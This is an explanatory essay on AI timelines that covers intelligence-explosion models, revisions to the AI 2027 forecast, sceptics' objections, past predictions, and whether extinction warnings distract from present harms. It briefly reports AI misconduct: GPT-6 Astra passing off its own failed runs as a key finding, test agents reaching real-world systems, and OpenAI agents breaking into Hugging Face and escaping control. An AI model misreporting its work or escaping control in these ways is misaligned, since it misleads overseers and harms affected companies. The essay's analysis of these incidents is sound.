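When people do the research, L grows only as fast as a company can hire. When AI does it, better software means more or cleverer researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to S. If computing power stays fixed, the growth rate becomes proportional to Sᵃ⁻ᵇ. Progress then slows down if b is greater than a, but speeds up if a is greater, because the added labour more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find.

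Small differences in these numbers have large effects. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, take just under three years. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the same improvement takes ten years. Only the first case resembles an intelligence explosion, even though AI does all the research in both.

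The equations also show why Lifland and colleagues consider speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold much more important than having employees work 1.7 times as fast. If a is 0.5 and computing power is unchanged, labour has to rise 2.9-fold to raise total effort 1.7-fold.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined each part of this feedback loop separately. He concluded that AI is adding more research labour than he had realised, and that full automation of AI research is therefore closer. He was less sure that an explosion would follow. Extra labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage would prevent any acceleration. But the shortage could still appear later, when a company has millions of automated researchers waiting for chips to run their experiments. Extra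 labour might eventually stop helping in a real laboratory, a possibility the formula leaves out because more labour always helps a little in it.

Davidson also points out that some algorithms may work only in very large models. If so, even the cleverest researchers could not discover them without larger training runs. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

The recent acceleration may have had causes other than AI. Davidson suggests that reinforcement learning may have made progress easier than anyone expected. That would make full automation look further away, but it would also suggest that research effort produces more progress than he had thought, which would strengthen the feedback loop once automation arrived. More staff or better data could also have contributed, but either would be weak evidence about the feedback loop.

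Lifland and colleagues applied a simple model of Davidson's to the new figures and got a forecast of superintelligence in about a year. That forecast assumes that software improvements alone can keep the process accelerating, which is the main point in dispute.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, combines all three steps. An American company automates coding early in 2027, uses that to automate the rest of AI research, and has superintelligence by about the end of the year. The scenario describes one plausible future in detail, not their median forecast. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI at publication was 2028.

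| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 | Original scenario |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder: late 2029 | A new model with less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated |
| February 2026 | Automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, if the pace held | Measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario |
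| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Three more months of evidence |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | New methods, including coding uplift |
| November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | METR's investigation at Anthropic |

The February entry comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. With more data, they raised the 65% to about 75% in July. They also warned that computing power and the number of human researchers would probably grow more slowly in future, which would delay the later stages unless AI compensated for the slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again in April, and Lifland's forecast moved by about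 as much as Kokotajlo's.

In November the forecasters also estimated the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028, and their answers ranged from 35% to 65%. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The latest revision may go too far. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. An uncertain estimate then suggested that this speed-up had happened, which could mean that either the model or the estimate was wrong. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, although they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

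Their two comparisons with *AI 2027* are also hard to reconcile. According to the July figures, AI was improving more slowly than in the scenario, yet by November the speed-up from automated research was supposedly five months ahead of it. Both findings could be right if AI is useful for research at a lower level of ability than the authors expected. Otherwise, the estimate of the speed-up is probably too high.

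### What other forecasters say

Several other people shortened their timelines in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, saw a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Because many of these forecasters were reacting to the same METR report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

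Larger groups have generally given later dates, though much of that evidence is now old. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians for the same questions had been 2060 and 2164. The 2023 survey mainly shows what experts used to expect, because ChatGPT was less than a year old and useful AI agents did not yet exist. Even so, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027.

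The 69-year gap between the two medians is an effect of wording. The earlier date was for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The later one was for when every occupation could be automated. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents were told in both questions to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it, so slow adoption shouldn't account for much of the gap unless they ignored the instruction. They probably pictured different things, perhaps a list of technical problems when asked about tasks and surgeons, teachers and plumbers when asked about occupations.

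The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has since set up an expert panel that repeatedly answers questions about AI. Its first results, in November 2025, came from 339 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the industry. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI could outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%.

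The institute asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched the world, so the 23% figure is not the probability of rapid progress. An expert who was certain progress would be moderate, but expected about a quarter of colleagues to disagree, could have given the same answer as one who saw roughly a one-in-four chance of rapid progress that everyone would recognise.

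On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, the median date for the first general AI system was about 2031 at the end of 2024. Four years earlier, it had been decades later. To count, a single system must pass a long test in which judges try to tell it from a person, answer difficult exam questions, write working programs and assemble a model car from its instructions. Its makers must also announce it publicly. Assembling the car requires robotics, but an AI could automate research without it. A forecaster who expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027 but no sufficiently skilled robots until 2031 would therefore give the same date as someone who expected both in 2031.

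## Why do others expect it much later, or not at all?

Forecasts of early superintelligence assume that AI that does well on tests will soon be able to do AI research, and that automated research would then keep speeding itself up. Some sceptics doubt that test results carry over to real work, or think that automated researchers would run short of computing power. Others expect the world to absorb AI over decades, or think that today's models lack an ability that more training will not provide.

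### Tests are not jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to hand its own work to AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. The graders used the standards they apply to colleagues, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to AI.

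The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts every task as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. One mistake shows why a laboratory full of such AI researchers would produce false results very quickly. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text allowance, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

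*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November, again with six models. No model met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

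The gap between two models with similar benchmark results supports the sceptics. But the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month, if the two rounds are comparable. And Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

Freelance work shows the same combination of low scores and fast growth. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, while GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3%. Even a high score would leave some doubt. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic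 value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike many jobs.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI could transform AI research while remaining bad at most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he concedes that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that one able to solve a famous mathematical problem can't edit his videos. But AI research has many goals that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is finding measures that a model can't game. The direct evidence so far favours her side. Owen (2026) answers the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "Early evidence from InnovationEval: No", referring to an Epoch test.

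### Researchers need chips

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, has a different objection. He doubts what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which the feedback loop packs ten years of progress into perhaps six months without any more computing power or real-world data. He thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that the loop would run that far.

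In the simple formula for research effort given earlier, extra labour always helps. A standard alternative in economics allows for a bottleneck:

E = (½Lʳ + ½Cʳ)¹ᐟʳ

Here L is research labour and C is computing power, both set to 1 at the start, and r is a number below zero. The further r is below zero, the harder it is to substitute labour for computing power. If C stays at 1, E can never exceed 2 to the power of −1/r, however many automated researchers the company adds. That ceiling is twice the original effort when r is −1 and 32 times the original when r is −0.2.

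METR estimated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the lower ceiling, so a rise to three would rule that ceiling out. But the estimate can't be used to tell a ceiling of five from one of 32, so Erdil and his opponents can both accept it and still expect very different futures.

Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo on 27 November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's own figure was 10–20% over three years for a software-only explosion. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated during 2027, whereas Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

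Erdil's dates seem to have moved earlier. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI would take another three decades. That forecast was for "AGI" and the newer one is for "full automation", which may be a different target, so the size of the change is uncertain. A one-in-five chance before 2029 is also hardly reassuring. Patel was surprised by how much the two men agreed on, including that civilisation needs a plan and does not have one.

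Kokotajlo expects limitations such as models' need for enormous amounts of data to disappear once AI does the research. That doesn't answer Erdil's objection, because the automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Patel has a better reply on data. He paid for a study comparing the datasets and model designs released between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering existing data and generating artificial data. Machine-learning researchers do that work, so AI might be able to take it over without new real-world data.

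### Technologies take decades to spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Invention can be fast while the other two stay slow. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise the work.

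Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool that Epic, an American medical software company, sold to hospitals. Outsiders found that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use.

Real-world testing can also slow the development of AI. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra summarises Narayanan's argument that self-driving cars and agents that book travel have to fail in the real world to learn from their failures. On his account, developers must wait for that data and find people willing to test the product while it is unreliable.

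Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea. They reject the picture of intelligence as a ladder with mice near the bottom, people higher up and a machine far above them. People's abilities depend heavily on their tools and knowledge, and modern people can do far more than distant ancestors whose brains were much the same. They prefer to ask about power, meaning the ability to change the world, which also depends on what access others allow.

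They expect that there are few important tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. Chance limits how well anyone can do at some of the other tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Their answer to the paper-clip machine is therefore that nobody would put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable at smaller things. They also argue that as AI improved, more people would have jobs supervising it, using methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access.

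The argument about adoption is much stronger for hospitals than for AI companies. Anthropic can use its own models without persuading anyone else, and they already lead about a quarter of its research. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore gives little protection against a dangerous capability that appears inside the company.

The objection that superintelligence is an incoherent concept is also weaker when the term is defined by tasks. If a system outperformed the best people at almost every intellectual task, observers could recognise that without a single scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that outperforming people is different from overpowering them is more convincing.

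Events in the summer of 2026 weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that people extend trust to AI gradually. During tests, agents at OpenAI and AISI reached real-world systems before anyone had decided to trust them with important work. But the harm was small and people stopped it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a normal technology with bugs.

### Something may be missing

Yann LeCun argues that models trained mainly to predict text don't learn what a small child learns by watching and touching things. He says they can't plan well because they have no dependable internal model of how the world will respond to an action. He proposes training "world models" that predict the consequences of actions, and the paper he co-wrote on superhuman adaptable intelligence emphasises how quickly a system can learn new skills. He still expects human-level AI fairly soon, so he is much more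 sceptical about present methods than about the goal.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related argument, that neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples and fail unpredictably further away. He wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. In July 2025 he claimed that two new models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had proved him right, because they did better when they could write and run code. But if adding such tools is enough to fix the weakness, it may not hold AI back for long.

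Some people close to the industry had similar doubts in 2025. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October that AGI was "still a decade away", and Ilya Sutskever said in November that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had written in June that continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job, was "a huge bottleneck".

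Games provide some evidence on this. Epoch AI had people and models play Earthborne Rangers, a long and complicated board game. According to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, people started badly, but the best of them mastered it after five games, while no model Epoch had tested ever did. Astra had probably not tried it yet. Mantell and Stewart report a similar gap in the computer game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling at the basic difficulty to winning over 90% of games, but at the hardest difficulty they won at most 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

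However, Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Those games are much shorter than Earthborne Rangers. The results would be consistent if models can now learn new rules within one session but are worse than people at building skill over many hours. That would still be a serious weakness in a researcher who has to learn from months of failed experiments.

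### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel once held a version of this objection himself. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could happen as early as 2027.

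He cites METR's findings at Anthropic, but mathematics seems to have influenced him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In 2026 they began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though some turned out to have similar solutions in old papers. That autumn, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In November the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was also proved with AI.

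The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mostly want to know which methods improve training. Persistently combining known ideas may therefore be enough. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already known.

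The comparison between mathematics and AI research is weakest on the point where Erdil's objection is strongest, the compute needed for experiments. A computer can check a proof with little compute, but testing a new training method may take a lot. The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can find things the best human experts missed, but they don't show that automated researchers would have enough chips to test their ideas.

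### How earlier predictions turned out

Both camps have made forecasts whose dates have passed.

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expecting fast progress** | | | |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research | Machines able to do any work a person can within 20 years | Failed |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Failed at five years; hospitals still need radiologists |
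| April 2024 | Elon Musk | AI smarter than the smartest human in 2025, or within two years | Failed |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Failed for software in general, though Anthropic said many of its teams got there |
| November 2026 | Paul Christiano | A one-in-three chance, within a year, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | Open |
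| **Expecting slow progress** | | | |
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun | Text alone would never teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Failed |
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus | Deep learning was "hitting a wall" | Failed on ability; his complaint about reliability still has force |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | A 2.3% chance (skilled forecasters) or 8.6% (specialists) of Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened in July 2025 |
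| January 2025 | Gary Marcus | No AGI in 2025 | Held, on most definitions |
| April 2025 | Erdil and Besiroglu | AGI in another three decades | Open |
| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | AGI a decade away | Open |

Christiano's forecast comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The tournament's forecasters gave an 8.6% chance to something that then happened. That doesn't strictly make them wrong, but they also underestimated AI on several other tests. Progress has been slower than the AI 2027 scenario described but much faster than most people expected.

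This is a small, hand-picked list, and people remember bold predictions that failed better than unremarkable ones that came true. Still, people who expected fast progress were usually wrong about when AI would replace whole professions or surpass people at everything, while sceptics were usually wrong about particular tasks with a clear right answer. AI research involves both kinds of work, because it has many measurable goals but also requires the judgement about experiments that Epoch found lacking.

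### What would change each side's mind

If 2029 arrives without an intelligence explosion, that alone will settle less than people may expect. Suppose an observer thinks Kokotajlo and Erdil equally likely to be right, and takes their chances of an explosion before 2029 to be 55% and 20%. If none happens, the observer's confidence in Kokotajlo should fall from 50% to 36%. If one does happen, it should rise to 73%. Some narrower observations over the next two years would be more informative:

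- **The speed of research.** If AI made progress at a leading company five or ten times as fast without a matching increase in chips, Erdil's bottleneck would look much less likely. If the speed-up stayed near two while the company added far more AI labour, Patel and Kokotajlo ought to push their dates back.
- **Epoch's research tasks.** A model that regularly designed and interpreted experiments to the standard of Epoch's staff would remove much of the first objection. Scores that stuck at 80% or 90% through 2028 would strengthen it.
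- **Learning on the job.** Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, by the end of that year, so a clear failure would surprise even someone with long timelines.
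- **Forecasting and persuasion.** If AI clearly outperformed teams of trained forecasters on political events, Narayanan and Kapoor would have lost one of their own tests.

Part of the dispute would remain even after all of this, because people mean different things by "AGI". When GPT-6 Astra came out, Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Karpathy could accept everything they say these models can do and still put AGI years away, because his definition requires more.

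The gap between Kokotajlo's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 exists partly because the dates refer to different events. Kokotajlo's is for automating AI research and Erdil's is for full automation, which could come much later. They really disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which depends largely on how far automated research could go before it needed more chips.

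## Does concern about extinction take attention from present harms?

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon superintelligence could arrive. Some researchers who study discrimination, working conditions and surveillance think warnings about extinction do damage regardless of the timing, because they draw attention away from people AI is already harming.

### The charge

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They named worker exploitation, data theft, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose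 their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products do. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" makes it harder to hold companies responsible because it encourages people to blame the machine instead of its builders.

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued in remarks reposted as *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that waiting for a threat to "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to everyone else don't yet matter.

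Critics repeated the charge when company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that companies market unreliable systems as "superintelligent" and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

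The strongest version of the charge is that warnings of extinction attract investment by making a product sound immensely powerful, and that legislators then ask the companies for advice about future systems and spend time on those systems that they could have spent on present ones. Meanwhile, the argument goes, officials put off enforcement they could carry out now, such as applying discrimination law to a biased hiring tool.

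The argument that worry about extinction increased investment in AI, and that this investment led people to neglect present harms, needs evidence for both steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the first step, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the worry did increase investment, that would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms.

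Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that companies did not invent the worry. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. But a warning can draw attention away from other subjects just as easily when it is sincere.

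### Does reading about extinction make people care less about bias?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI makes the public less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter.

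If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
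| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since a researcher who tests dozens will find some effects by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May looks like distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Otherwise, the headlines either left concern about immediate harms unchanged or slightly increased it.

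Five headlines are far less exposure than the months of coverage in 2026. A bigger limitation is that participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't also spend it on hiring software. Legislators also hear from lobbyists and depend on advisers whose expertise reflects what funders chose to support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence that concern about extinction doesn't distract individuals, but leaves open how it affects agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

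In the same data, participants in June 2024 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among their main worries. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, although extinction would plainly be worse than any amount of misinformation. A ten-point scale can't record that someone considers one outcome a million times worse than another, so the ratings can't show how people would divide a budget between the two kinds of harm.

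*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 dangers, from bias to existential threats. The voters considered the dangers more likely and more serious than the experts did, and preferred slower development. Both surveys predate the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed how people weigh these dangers. But data centres and jobs were still prominent issues in the November midterms, so the warnings did not make voters forget other concerns.

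### What have governments worked on?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has 113 articles. Forty-four of them cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit, policing and border control. Six cover general-purpose models, and only one of these sets out the extra duties for developers of the most capable models. Counting articles is a crude measure, but it suggests that European legislators spent far more effort on present harms than on anything resembling superintelligence.

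The timetable of the EU's AI Act gives the critics more support. Duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Duties for high-risk systems were due to follow a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. Gebru and colleagues feared this kind of postponement, but the Commission's reasons were late technical standards and the burden on business, not concern about extinction.

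Britain's AISI dropped its focus on bias in 2025 but kept working on loss of control, which also seems to support the charge that concern about extinction takes attention from present harms. However, ministers made that change to promote security and growth, and much of the institute's other work is on human misuse.

Present harms gained little attention when governments turned away from the subject of extinction at the Paris summit, or in New Delhi a year later. If talk of extinction had been crowding them out, they should have gained more. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's entire order on AI, which ended its provisions on civil rights as well as those on dangerous models. In these cases, economic growth was the main competitor for governments' attention.

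The alarm of 2026 may even have helped. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) thinks the hype benefits the companies, but concedes that it has led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation. She points to a bipartisan safety bill in Congress, which had stalled, and a flurry of new action from states and cities. These few cases had many causes, so they can't rule out that extinction talk distracts governments from present harms, but they make it unlikely to be the main reason governments neglect them.

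The charge is harder to dismiss when it concerns research. Someone who spends a career studying rogue AI is not spending it studying discrimination by AI systems, though that person might otherwise have worked in an unrelated field such as finance.

### Ordinary harms that add up

Both sides tend to assume that a harm is either ordinary or existential. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns differed from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) questions that division by describing two routes to catastrophe.

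In a decisive catastrophe, one very powerful system causes a sudden disaster, as the paper-clip machine does. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh sets her example in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible for people to agree on facts. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable markets crash. People who no longer trust any source of information riot instead of cooperating, AI systems in hospitals and communications fail under conditions they were not built for, and regional conflicts grow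 into wars.

The danger arises without superintelligence, because each harm makes the next one harder to contain. On this view, an official who limits surveillance or disinformation today also reduces existential risk, so someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to help. The two routes still call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that watch for accumulating damage as financial regulators do.

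The doubtful step is the last one, that the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one, but gives no probability for either.

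Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that present AI can worsen other existential risks, a more modest claim that is easier to defend. For example, AI could spread false reports during a nuclear crisis, though the weapons would cause the catastrophe.

Neither argument covers every present harm, as Kasirzadeh accepts. A biased hiring tool can be a serious injustice and still add almost nothing to the risk of collapse. People who work on such injustices might reasonably object to having to justify their work by linking it to extinction.

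### Measures that serve both aims, and measures that don't

The incidents of 2026 are hard to assign to one side. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a real company and also escaped their developer's control. Several of the measures that governments are considering would help with both problems:

| Measure | Against present harms | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Victims and regulators learn of a breach sooner | Patterns of agents exceeding their instructions become visible |
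| Outside testing | Testers can look for bias, bad medical advice and help for criminals | Testers can look for deception and attempts at self-copying |
| Cyber defence | Hospitals and pension systems are harder to attack | An escaped model has fewer computers to move to |
| Liability for what a model does | Victims can claim compensation | Developers have a reason not to run what they can't control, though nobody can sue after an extinction |

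People can support most of these without agreeing about superintelligence. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, considers the extinction claims unsubstantiated. But she also points to the rigorous methods already used in risk assessment, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page.

People who support the same measure to reduce both extinction risk and present harms may still disagree about how to use it, since a testing team of ten must choose what to test for. Some measures would also help with one aim but hinder the other. Gebru and colleagues want companies to publish their model designs, while someone who fears an intelligence explosion may want those designs kept secret. Confining advanced AI to a few closely watched laboratories would make it easier to control, but would concentrate power further, which Gebru and colleagues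 count as a present harm.

Slowing AI development presents the clearest trade-off between reducing extinction risk and addressing present harms, because it could delay medical discoveries. In an invented example, a one-year slowdown postpones treatments that would have saved 100,000 lives. With about eight billion people alive, the slowdown would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 80,000. Critics of existential-risk research distrust such calculations because a guessed probability too small to measure, multiplied by eight billion, can outweigh deaths that doctors could count. The conflict is smaller in practice than in the example, because scientists could keep using existing models while companies slowed the training of new ones.

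### The reverse charge

By the same calculation, the critics can reject the slowdown because of the lost treatments only if they are confident that it would reduce the chance of extinction by less than one in 80,000, and nobody has evidence that precise. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, applies the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle justifies investigating the danger but not every expensive precaution, because people can imagine any number of unlikely disasters.

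The reverse charge also comes from the political left, where much of the criticism of extinction talk began. On the day Lennard's article appeared, the left-wing magazine *The Nation* published Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used to think young researchers who devoted their careers to rogue AI were wasting their talent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026), he says he changed his mind because the people making alarming predictions had a better record than those who dismissed AI as hype, although the record of past forecasts is more mixed than he suggests.

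Present harms have a claim to priority because their victims already exist, but the argument for giving them most of the effort depends on a forecast of AI progress. Brookings recommended that division in July 2025 partly because, it said, there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Thirteen months later, AI was leading about a quarter of the research and development work at Anthropic.

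## If the danger is not imminent, why regulate early?

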